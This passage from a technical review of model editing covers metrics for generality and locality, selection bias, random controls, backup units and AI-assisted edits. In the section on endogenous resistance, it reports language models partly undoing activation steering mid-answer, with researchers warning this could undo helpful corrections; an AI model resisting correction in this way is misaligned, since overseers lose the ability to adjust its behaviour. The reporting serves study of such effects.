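locality = share of pairs (e, x), where x is unrelated to e, for which fₑ(x) = f(x)

This generality score can overstate an edit's benefit if the original model already got some of the similar inputs right. Suppose it got 60 out of 100 right, and the edit corrects 20 of the 40 errors but breaks 10 of the 60 correct answers. Generality is then 70%, but the unedited model would have scored 60%. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only on images that the original model got wrong. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) likewise counts only the share of previous errors that an edit corrects, which is 50% in this example.

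The locality formula has a different flaw, because it penalises an edit for correcting an unrelated mistake. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure how many previously correct answers stay correct after the edit, as Qiu and colleagues did for ReasonEdit.

Scores for language models also depend on how the model produces its answer. Some tests supply the correct earlier words at each step, so the model only has to predict the next one. Zhu and colleagues instead make the model write the whole answer unaided, and note that scores are much lower.

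### From near-copies to new sources

To test whether a correction generalises, researchers use inputs ranging from slight variations of the corrected input to data from an entirely different source. The table lists these tests in rough order of difficulty.

| New inputs | Example | How an edit could pass without repairing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of the corrected input | The same question in other words, or a blurred copy of the picture | By repeating the corrected answer for near-copies |
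| The same fault in other classes | An edit made with snowy police vans, tested on snowy school buses | By responding to an artificial texture, if software created the fault |
| Naturally rare cases | Unaltered photographs of volleyballs that the model labels as basketballs | By answering "volleyball" more often |
| Data from a new source | Scans from a different machine, or unseen levels of a game | By favouring an answer that is common in the new data |

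Harder tests can change the verdict on a method, as Santurkar and colleagues' tests across classes did for fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues built several of these tests for models that answer questions about medical scans. They took the correct answers from existing datasets and used a language model to sort the cases by finding, body part and type of scan. The table shows the share of previous errors corrected after a series of edits, as a range across four medical models. LoRA changes the model's behaviour everywhere, while BalancEdit stores each correction and applies it only to inputs within a certain distance of it.

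| New inputs | LoRA | BalancEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Same finding and question, other images | 69–98% | 39–79% |
| Same image, question reworded | 62–77% | 48–59% |
| Same finding, different scanner, view or type of scan | 39–58% | 16–53% |
| Same finding alongside other findings | 34–68% | 22–31% |

Rewording was harder for LoRA than a change of image, so the order of difficulty isn't fixed. But a test limited to the first row would have made these corrections look much more effective than they are in practice.

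### Choosing an edit and measuring it

An edit can't be measured fairly on the inputs used to choose it, because choosing the best result also selects for luck. Suppose someone tries 20 useless edits on the same test set. Each edit changes ten predictions, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or cause one. Any one edit has a 5.5% chance of correcting at least eight errors. If the edits change different predictions, the chance that at least one of the 20 will do so is about two in three, but that edit's expected gain on new inputs is still zero.

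Researchers usually make edits with one set of inputs, choose between them using a separate validation set, and test the chosen edit on a third set.

The hand edits in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* are a good test of this rule. The researchers looked for errors where the classifier had recognised the right concepts but its final weights led to the wrong label. In one case it labelled a hamper "shopping basket". Hampers are more often woven, so the researchers chose the concept "made of rope or string". They raised its weight for "hamper" by Δw and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount. If the concept's activation is a, the edit closes the gap between the two scores by 2aΔw, so the change they needed was:

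Δw = (gap + safety margin) / 2a

With a gap of 1, a margin of 0.5 and an activation of 3, Δw would be 0.25.

Five such edits changed ten of the final layer's 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and broke 17, a net gain of 21 predictions, or 0.042 percentage points. The researchers point out that the edits affected ten classes with a total of 500 validation images, which would make the gain 4.2 percentage points on those classes. This assumes that all 55 changed predictions were for images from those classes, but changing the score for "hamper" can also change the prediction for a picture of something else.

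A gain of 0.04 points looks like noise, since chance alone gives an accuracy measured on 50,000 images a standard error of about 0.2 points. But both versions of the classifier saw the same images, so a paired test can ignore the 49,945 predictions that stayed right or stayed wrong. If the edits had no real tendency to help, each of the 55 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 38 to 17:

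p = 2 × [C(55, 38) + C(55, 39) + … + C(55, 55)] / 2⁵⁵ ≈ 0.0065

Here C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 55 changes. A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 155, which seems good evidence that the edits helped.

That probability is valid only if the validation images were not used to choose the edits, and they probably were. The researchers call the five edits "beneficial" and say they found them in a quick exploration, but don't report how many others they tried. They also recommend checking each edit on validation data. If they kept these five because the edits did well on the same images, the evidence is weaker, because the best of 20 useless edits can look good by chance. The 38 corrections may also include the five images that prompted the edits. Without those, the split is 33 to 17 and p rises to about 0.033. The test treats the 55 changes as independent,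 though only five edits produced them. Choosing the edits on half of the images and counting the changes on the other half would have avoided most of these problems.

### Thirty people who couldn't see the score

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) hid the results so that they couldn't influence the choice of edits. They trained classifiers in nine situations where one class always appeared with something irrelevant. In one, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test pictures of keyboards had no cats.

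Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and removed those that seemed irrelevant. They took about 34 seconds per situation and removed 3.65 concepts on average. They learned how accurate the models were only after finishing all nine situations. The table shows the models' average accuracy on test pictures of the affected class.

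| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Same number of concepts removed at random | 60.4% |
| Concepts removed by participants | 71.9% |
| Concepts removed by software that could see test accuracy | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on pictures like the test pictures | 82.4% |

The second row shows that removing just any prominent concepts didn't help, so the gain came from the participants' judgement. The last two rows use information the participants didn't have and show roughly how much improvement was possible. All 30 participants improved accuracy on average, but only eight improved it in every situation. These figures don't count any new errors on the other classes.

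### Controls for a lucky or general effect

Any large enough change to a network alters some of its outputs, so researchers need to compare their edit with an arbitrary one of similar size. The simplest control is to edit random units. In *GAN Dissection*, ablating 20 random units left image quality unchanged. For a steering vector, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length.

Matching a random edit to the real one in size may not be enough, because two edits of the same size can disrupt a model to very different degrees. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also used random edits that changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real edit did. The real steering vectors gained an average of 0.124 on held-out inputs across 109 settings, while all the controls stayed close to zero. This supports the chosen directions, although the paper notes that other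 directions might produce the same behaviour.

Researchers shuffle the labels and rerun the procedure used to find the real direction, because a random direction doesn't test that procedure. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a random direction that follows the usual pattern of activations shows whether any typical change would move the output, while shuffled labels show whether the fitting procedure produces the effect even without the information it is supposed to use.

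*SteerCheck* (2026) describes one way to shuffle, for steering vectors that average the differences dᵢ between paired examples. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

v = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ) / n, where each ε is +1 or −1

Shuffling can leave more of the original direction than expected. If all the differences were identical, any shuffled vector that didn't cancel out would point in exactly the same direction as the original vector or the opposite one. *SteerCheck* therefore measures how closely the shuffled vectors line up with the original.

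When an edit includes retraining, researchers should also compare it with ordinary training on the same data. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) asked crowd workers whether image patches that strongly activated each unit showed something relevant. They removed the units judged irrelevant and retrained the final layer. On a test with waterbirds and landbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 28.4% to 69.0%. Training the original model for longer gave 22.5%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

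However, the method removed 1,034 of the layer's 2,048 units, and it wasn't compared with removing the same number of random units and then retraining the final layer, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the workers' answers.

### Locality tests close to the edit

Random unrelated inputs are an easy test of locality because an edit is unlikely to affect them. Harder tests use inputs that resemble the corrected one in some way but need a different answer. Yang and colleagues' images near the boundary between two labels serve a similar purpose.

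For models that take both pictures and text, *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) builds such tests from the edit. It pairs the original question with a random picture or no picture, and the original picture with a random question. Edited models often gave the corrected answer to familiar-looking questions regardless of the picture. In a test that only rewords the question and keeps the picture, this fault would look like good generality.

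Zhu and colleagues found an even larger problem when they kept the scan and changed the question. LoRA edits scored well on generality, but afterwards the four models retained only 3–11% of their previously correct answers to other questions about the same scan. With BalancEdit, they retained 55–77%. When the question stayed the same and the scan was unrelated, the models edited with LoRA retained 46–69% of their correct answers.

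### Corrections to imagined games

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined several of these controls to test world models, which are networks that predict the next frames of a game or simulation. Each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so the effects of a single edit can grow or fade. The researchers edited activations while the model produced one frame, then let it generate eight more without edits. The edited and unedited runs used the same actions and random noise.

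If q(h) is the quality of the frame h steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100, the two measures are:

immediate gain = average of q(0) with the edit − q(0) without it

sustained gain = average of q(h) with the edit − q(h) without it, for h = 1 to 8

The corrections came from recorded frames instead of people. The researchers ran the real frame through the model to get reference activations. Copying these into the model gave a positive sustained gain in all nine combinations of three world models and three tasks, so useful corrections were possible at the chosen layers. However, this method requires the real frame's activations for every new case.

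The study also tested ten methods that learn a correction rule from training cases and apply it to new cases without the reference. The researchers tuned each method on validation cases and tested it on game episodes or levels not used for fitting or tuning. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 had a lower sustained gain on these new episodes or levels than in validation. In 25, a gain in validation became a loss on the new ones. The table shows some of the larger effects, in points of sustained gain.

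| Model and task | Method | Validation | New sources | Random edit of equal size | Full reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | Normalised probe | +4.63 | −1.06 | −0.23 | +10.76 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | Manifold | +3.83 | −2.94 | 0.00 | +9.01 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | Normalised probe | +3.17 | +2.25 | +0.01 | +4.14 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | LoReFT | +5.06 | +3.22 | +0.24 | +0.92 |

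To find out why corrections failed, Yao and colleagues shrank the reference correction to the size of the learned one. In three cases they examined closely, the learned correction became harmful on new sources while the reference correction still helped at that size, so the learned rules had pushed the activations in the wrong direction. In another case, even the reference correction did little at the smaller size, so the learned correction was mainly too weak.

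Some of the drop from validation to test probably comes from selection. The researchers chose each method's strength by its sustained gain on only 6 validation cases for Crafter, 12 for Cartpole and 25 for CoinRun. Scores selected this way would tend to fall on new episodes even if those episodes were no harder. Many of the effects were also tiny, so some of the 25 reversals may be noise.

In another control, the researchers asked each learned method to change nothing, using the model's own prediction as the target. LoReFT still gained 3.22 points on DreamerV3 Cartpole, which casts doubt on its original result there, the best in the table. It seems to have learned a shift that generally improves the model's predictions, whatever the particular error. This is useful, but it differs from recognising and correcting a mistake.

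The researchers also trained a version of LoReFT to improve the four frames after the edit instead of the edited frame. This version had a higher sustained gain than ordinary LoReFT in five of the nine combinations. On DIAMOND Cartpole it gained 3.24 points, compared with 0.32 for ordinary LoReFT, but on DIAMOND CoinRun it lost 1.17 points while ordinary LoReFT gained 0.39.

### What studies seldom measure

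Most tests of a single edit reveal little about what happens when edits accumulate. Yang and colleagues restored the original model before each new correction, so their locality scores can't show whether small side effects add up. Zhu and colleagues tested series of edits and found that some methods lost most of their corrections. After a series of edits with MEND, which uses a second network to calculate weight changes, the four medical models answered 9–31% of the corrected questions correctly.

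Few studies check whether a correction remains appropriate as circumstances change. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an edit taught a model to recognise consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces) in a patient's lung scan. Three months later the patient's lungs were healthy, but the edited model still reported consolidation on the follow-up scan, which the original model had read correctly. Even the reference corrections in *RolloutFaith* often faded within eight frames. In one CoinRun example, a correction raised accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight frames later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit.

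There is also little evidence on whether different people would make the same edit. Lee and colleagues had almost 6,000 participants, but only one person judged each image patch used to select units, so the study couldn't measure agreement. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' 30 participants all worked on the same models, but the main results compare their accuracy rather than the concepts they chose. Very different edits can produce similar scores. In *Scalpel and Brush*, an AI agent repeatedly chose which units to remove from the same language model to make it smaller, and its selections barely overlapped between runs.

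## Why do many corrections fail to carry over?

A correction can fix the mistake that prompted it and still fail on new inputs. The edited units may also have other functions, or other units may be able to produce the same fault. The direction that researchers edit may correlate with the mistake without causing it. Even when an edit targets the right units or direction, a single example seldom shows which other inputs the correction should apply to.

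### Units with several jobs

A single unit can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One unit was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, tall birds and combination locks. Ablating the first unit might stop false reports of lipstick, but it could also remove evidence for boars.

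Similar conflicts occur in language models. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that strengthening units chosen for judging sentiment improved a Llama 2 model's performance on that task by 10.7% but lowered it on commonsense reasoning by 11.8%. Strengthening units chosen for commonsense reasoning improved performance on that task by 10.7% but lowered it on sentiment by 18.3%.

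A unit that contributes to a fault may also be useful elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that units linked to repetitive text also help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Ablating the late-layer units cut the model's recall of repeated patterns by up to 60%, though it improved accuracy on inputs with no pattern. Someone who ablated such units to stop repetition loops could weaken the model's ability to learn from examples without noticing.

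Narrow tests can miss this damage. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model whose weights had been edited with ROME to change facts such as the capital of Albania. A test that compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change. But in longer answers, the edited model often drifted into Albanian or Soviet politics and was more likely to justify harm or deception.

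The best response is to edit units that are more selective. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested GPT-2, an early language model, on 53 words with more than one meaning. Ablating units that responded to one meaning made the model worse at predicting sentences with that meaning and barely affected its predictions for the other. The effect was 6.6 times more specific than that of ablating units that didn't distinguish the meanings.

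Sparse autoencoders also aim for selectivity, but replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction can lower accuracy. In one comparison in *DUNE* (2026), four kinds of sparse autoencoder reduced a model's accuracy from 97.17% to between 79.75% and 95.11%, before anyone edited a component. The DUNE method, which separates the concepts mixed together in a unit, kept accuracy at 97.10%. Even an edit to a well-separated component may not stay isolated, because later layers can amplify, weaken or redirect the change (*Neural FOXP2*, 2026).

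### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early large test of selective components, had mixed results. Researchers steered the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 autoencoder components, or features, related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, scores on a general knowledge test changed little for any of the features. Outside that range, scores fell sharply, and some settings made the model unusable. A user therefore can't keep strengthening an edit until it works on the hardest cases.

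Features also had effects outside their apparent subject. Raising a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic attributed these unexpected effects partly to the fact that it chose features by the text that activated them instead of by their effects on the model's output.

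Strengthening either of two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", worked better and tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. The neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy on the bias questions, while the other did not. The scores were noisy because they relied on ten sampled answers per question, and in a limited comparison, written instructions were about as well targeted as steering. The later methods described above choose components by their effect on the output, which addresses one of the weaknesses Anthropic identified.

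### When other units keep the fault going

Removing a unit may leave its fault in place if another unit takes over. Suppose a unit with activation p produces a fault, and a backup unit has activation b = max(0, 1 − p). The strength of the fault is p + b. When p = 1, the backup is inactive and the fault has strength 1. Ablating the first unit sets p to 0 and raises b to 1, so the fault stays at 1. Ablating only the backup also changes nothing, which makes it look irrelevant. Removing the fault requires ablating both units.

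In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a well-known case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name. The gap between the two names' scores was originally 2.57, and ablating these heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

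Although the backups preserved a correct answer here, backups could also preserve a fault. This may explain the repetition loops that remained after Lazaridis and colleagues zeroed three units.

Gong and colleagues' remedy is to rank units again after removing the main ones:

growth = effect of ablating the unit with the main units gone − effect with them present

In the small example, the backup's growth is 1 − 0 = 1, while a unit that does nothing scores 0. In GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for guessing. The remedy depends on having found the right main units. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94.1% figure fell to about 40%.

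Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the compensating units already oppose the main unit in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. Let λ be the strength of the main unit's signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for removed and −1 for reversed. A later unit's contribution to the answer is then:

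contribution = own + γλ

If own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the unit contributes −1.5 normally, −0.5 when the signal is halved and 0.5 when it is gone. Compensation therefore grows steadily as the main unit weakens, with no threshold. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 directions that the main units could reach followed this pattern, with 52 opposing the main units and 16 reinforcing them. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in the GPT-2 circuit also followed it, and all seven opposed the main heads.

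The disagreement affects how easily someone could find the compensating units in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that scoring single units in the intact model can't detect a perfectly dormant backup. But Ahmad and colleagues partly predicted the size of a unit's response from the model's weights, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The backups in GPT-2 Small don't seem completely hidden, since even the methods Gong and colleagues applied to the intact model did better than guessing. On either account, it makes sense to measure the remaining units again after an edit.

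### Returning to the topic while being steered

A steering edit can also lose some of its effect partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain various subjects and strengthened an unrelated autoencoder component throughout. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although a stray reference to optics remained.

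Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, and no model restarted without steering. Ablating 26 components associated with these recoveries lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating random components did not lower it.

Off-topic text can itself trigger a restart. An unsteered copy of the model restarted 7–13.5% of the time when given the beginning of an off-topic answer, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's.

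The text accounts for less of what happened after a restart. With steering still on, the average relevance score was 8.7 for answers written from scratch, 30.4 for continuations of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 for what the model wrote after its own restart. But the researchers selected only episodes in which restarting improved the answer, which biases the last figure upward.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same recovery could undo a helpful edit, since the model can't distinguish helpful from harmful steering. They didn't test this, because all their edits pushed answers off topic. The 3.8% recovery rate is too low to explain most failed corrections, though it excludes any recovery that the model didn't mention in its output.

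### Detecting a fault without controlling it

A direction in a model's activations can predict mistakes without causing them. Suppose a language model often gets questions about obscure people wrong. A probe could predict many of these errors from a direction that represents how obscure a person is, but shifting the activations along that direction wouldn't supply the missing facts.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones could be used to correct the wrong ones. They asked seven language models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions. They found such a direction for each model and added it to the activations just before the model began its answer, at six strengths, three positive and three negative. None of the 42 combinations of model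 and strength corrected any wrong answers.

The researchers caution that they edited only one position in one layer. Steering a different layer also corrected nothing, but they didn't try several positions or layers together. They can't tell whether the direction was only a by-product of the errors or the edit was too limited to correct them.

The probes were also weak detectors. They ranked a random error above a random correct answer only 58–73% of the time, and in the five larger models, the model's confidence in its own words detected errors better. The test also counted an admission of ignorance as a failure, even though steering can't produce a fact that the model never learned. Roy and colleagues don't report how often steering changed an answer, so some of the edits may have had little effect.

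In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) counted both the errors that edits fixed and the correct answers that they broke. The task was to recognise medical hazards in 400 cases, of which physicians judged 144 hazardous and 256 harmless. The researchers tested concept edits on Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer, and the other edits on Qwen 2.5 7B. The table includes only the hazardous cases.

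| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard-related autoencoder components raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
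| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept edits seem to have worked by disturbing the model in general. Zeroing hazard concepts should make hazards harder to detect, yet it fixed 17 misses, and zeroing random concepts fixed more. Nearly all of Steerling's concept activations were already close to zero, so the model may have relied on information outside its concept layer.

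Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the autoencoder edits, but the edits may also have failed to take effect. Even the random control changed no results, although passing activations through an imperfect autoencoder usually disturbs a model. The researchers trained the autoencoder on only the 400 cases. About 1,455 of its 16,384 components were active at a time, which is a lot for a method meant to produce a few clear components.

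Steering at layers 22 and 23 used almost the same method, adding the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards. At strength 5, the layer-23 edit fixed ten more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke six more than it fixed. The direction therefore seems to influence the output somewhat, and the edit at strength 1 failed partly because it was too weak. Strength 10 had no random control, and the table can't show whether stronger steering caused false alarms on the harmless cases.

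At strength 10, the steering vector left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected, even though it was derived from those same cases. The edit mostly failed on its own examples, so this result doesn't show whether it would generalise to new ones.

The study contrasts these results with a probe that ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time, while Qwen detected only 45% of the hazards. This gap probably overstates how much information about hazards Qwen encoded but did not use in its answers. A better method of reading those answers raised its detection rate to 73%. The probe's score may also partly reflect the source of the cases. Physicians wrote half of them, and 66% of those were hazards, compared with 6% of the real patient messages in the other half. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would score about 83% on the same ranking measure.

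The researchers propose editing several layers at once, retraining the model, or using the probe to flag cases for a person to review. Flagging requires only that the probe detect likely errors, so it could help even if editing along the probe's direction has no effect.

### One exemplar, several rules

Suppose someone edits a language model to state that the musician Spike Hughes came from Philadelphia instead of London. The edit specifies the answer to one question but doesn't determine how the model should answer others. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, call this a problem of identifiability. Two edited models can fit the correction perfectly but answer other questions differently, so their fit to the correction gives no basis for choosing between them. Which model results depends on the editing method's inductive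 bias, meaning everything that makes it favour one solution over another, such as which layer it changes and how large its training steps are.

Their main example is MEMIT, which often turns a correction about one fact into a shortcut tied to the subject's name. After the edit linking Spike Hughes to Philadelphia, an affected model might assign a higher probability to "Philadelphia" than to the right answer when asked for his profession. The table shows how often models gave the edited answer a higher probability than the right one, before and after editing.

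| Model | Other questions about the same subject | The same question about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% → 72.9% | 10.4% → 18.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% → 70.3% | 16.2% → 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.3% → 75.3% | 13.8% → 18.6% |

The shortcut arises because MEMIT writes the correction at the person's name, which in "Spike Hughes originates from" means at "Hughes". These models process text from left to right, so the activations there cannot reflect the words "originates from". MEMIT's exemplars put random text before the sentence but keep the sentence the same, so they don't penalise a model for favouring "Philadelphia" whenever the name appears.

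A routine setting such as the learning rate can matter more than a carefully designed constraint. MEMIT-LTI adds three constraints to prevent this kind of shortcut. Ordinary MEMIT did better on every measure after Ye and colleagues cut its learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowed more steps. At the usual rate of 0.5, it also fitted the corrections, but it pushed activations far outside their normal range.

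### Would more exemplars or a stated reason help?

More exemplars help if they eliminate some of the rules that a correction might follow. The table shows four such rules for the earlier example of the apple with an "iPod" note. In this example, the classifier recognises the real iPod only by its lettering.

| Rule | Apple with "iPod" note | Apple with "pizza" note | Mug with "iPod" note | Real iPod |
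|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "apple" if there is writing | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ignore the word "iPod" | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Ignore all writing | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Ignore notes stuck to objects | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Twenty more pictures of apples with "iPod" notes would not rule out any of the four rules. The other three pictures rule out all but "ignore notes stuck to objects". But "ignore handwriting", a rule not in the table, would also fit all four pictures and would fail on a printed sticker. Exemplars can reduce the ambiguity without removing it, and each one adds to the data and computation that editing was supposed to save. Even rules learned from many cases can fail. Yao and colleagues found that corrections to imagined games became harmful on new levels.

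Tests need the same variety. SHIFT's success on biographies doesn't show that it removed a general concept of gender, because *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* got similar results by deleting gendered words.

Some ambiguity concerns the edit rather than the model's behaviour. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in a layer's activations into a change in the output. If the later layers ignore some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0, and adding v₀ to a steering vector v makes no difference:

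J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, calculated vectors for five traits, such as politeness, each from 50 pairs of prompts. Adding random perpendicular directions to a vector made little difference to the output across varied sets of prompts. Vectors calculated in two different ways also had similar effects, even when they pointed in very different directions. In one case, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, which may mean that neither had much effect.

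This ambiguity is harmless wherever the two edits produce the same output. But J can change from one input to another, so v₀ might have no effect on the later layers' output for the tested prompts but change it for a new one.

A stated reason can identify the intended rule more directly than examples can. If the reason is "the note isn't part of the object", the model shouldn't ignore the lettering on a real iPod, because that lettering is part of the object. A model can use a reason included in its prompt, as in ReasonEdit, where adding explanations improved answers to the original question about new images. But a reason can be ambiguous, since "note" may or may not include a printed sticker.

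Ye and colleagues found that a capable language model can sometimes work out the consequences of an edit by itself. They edited one fact at a time, then asked questions that combined the edited fact with another one, such as which food is associated with Spike Hughes's home city. In an ordinary chat format, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for using the new fact correctly after a ROME edit, up from 6.4 before editing. About 57% of answers got full marks and 24% got none. Most correct answers stated the edited fact first and then reasoned from it.

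The same edited model still contained the shortcut. When the researchers tested it outside the chat format, the model favoured the edited answer on 67% of other questions about the same subject. Step-by-step reasoning is also little help to an ordinary image classifier, which produces its label in a single pass, with no written intermediate step where it could use the correction.

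## Can an AI system replace the person who diagnoses the error?

AI systems can now do much of the work of finding a fault and writing an edit, but in most of the successful cases so far, people had already described the fault or supplied an example of the right behaviour. The work includes naming a model's components, judging which ones are relevant, proposing an edit and deciding whether to keep it. AI models already name the components in some tools, such as Monitor, which linked a mistake about decimals to neurons for Bible verses.

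### Two attempts from 2024

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person who judges each component's relevance in SHIFT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as part of a test for comparing autoencoders. For each component, they showed Claude five passages that strongly activated the component and the five words the component made most likely. Claude then scored how strongly the component related to concepts such as gender and profession, on a scale from 0 to 4.

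Claude often gave a score of 0 to components that were in fact related to a concept. In SHIFT, a mistake like this could remove a component that helps to identify someone's profession, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. They also labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the prompt where Claude disagreed. They measured the final agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

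Kappa was 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender. If chance alone would produce 64% agreement, a kappa of 0.44 means about 80% agreement. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers seem to have measured agreement on the same examples they used to adjust the prompt. The judge also made little difference to the comparison of autoencoders, since scores with and without it correlated at 0.81.

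Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, asked GPT-4o to propose the edit. They named a classifier's concepts by hand, then gave GPT-4o a misclassified picture and the weights of the concepts that contributed most. In one case, the classifier scored a picture of an electric ray 1.97 for "stingray" and 1.65 for "electric ray". The concept "blue dotted ray skin" had an activation of 2.45, so raising its weight for "electric ray" by 0.14 would have corrected the label.

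GPT-4o's changes were often too strong and caused errors on other images, so the researchers multiplied each change by a number between 0 and 1. To find the best possible edit, they searched for the best number using the test images, so the results don't show how well such edits generalise. When they searched using the training images instead, the edit always corrected the chosen image but sometimes caused errors on others.

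### A robot that lets go too soon

By late 2026, AI systems were editing much larger models. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) credits MIT researchers with introducing the term "weight-space programming" on 2 November 2026. In weight-space programming, a language model reads another network's weights and writes new ones directly, without gradient descent.

Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, tested this only in a simulator, using π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the robot usually picked up the cube and dropped it too early, and it succeeded in only 3 of 32 attempts. With the clearer instruction "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", it succeeded in 22 of 32.

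To find the cause, the researchers replayed 21 recorded moments when the robot let go too early. They kept the images, the arm's position and the random noise the same and changed only the wording. Renaming the cube made no difference, but when they moved the phrase "in the bowl" next to the cube's name, the robot let go in only one to three of the replays. The model seemed to treat the banana as the only object that belonged in the bowl.

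The edit makes the model process the original instruction as it would process the clearer one. A Claude Opus session run by the researchers built it in four steps:

1. It ran both instructions through the model for six of the recorded moments.
2. In each of 17 layers, it recorded the inputs to one weight matrix under the original instruction, at 72 positions. Their averages over the six moments are the keys. Of the 72 positions, 32 hold parts of the camera images, and the rest hold the arm's state and other parts that both prompts share.
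3. It recorded how the clearer instruction changed what the layer added at each position. These differences are the values.
4. It calculated a weight change that turns each key into its value.

If the keys are the rows of K and the values are the rows of V, the change is:

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

This extends the memory formula for image generators to many keys at once. With one key and λ = 0, it gives the same rank-one update as before, with the identity matrix as C. A small λ limits the change when similar keys must map to different values. Suppose the keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) should produce outputs of 0 and 1. An exact fit requires a weight of 10 on the second input. With λ set by the paper's rule, that weight is about 8.3 and the outputs are about 0.08 and 0.92.

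On 128 held-out starts, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106. It fixed 81 failed attempts and broke 2 successful ones. On the first 64 of these starts, the original model succeeded 13 times, the model with a random change of the same size succeeded 9 times, and the edited model succeeded 50 times. The original model succeeded 57 times when given the clearer instruction, so the edit gave most of the improvement that rewording did. The edit is therefore useful mainly when nobody can change the instruction.

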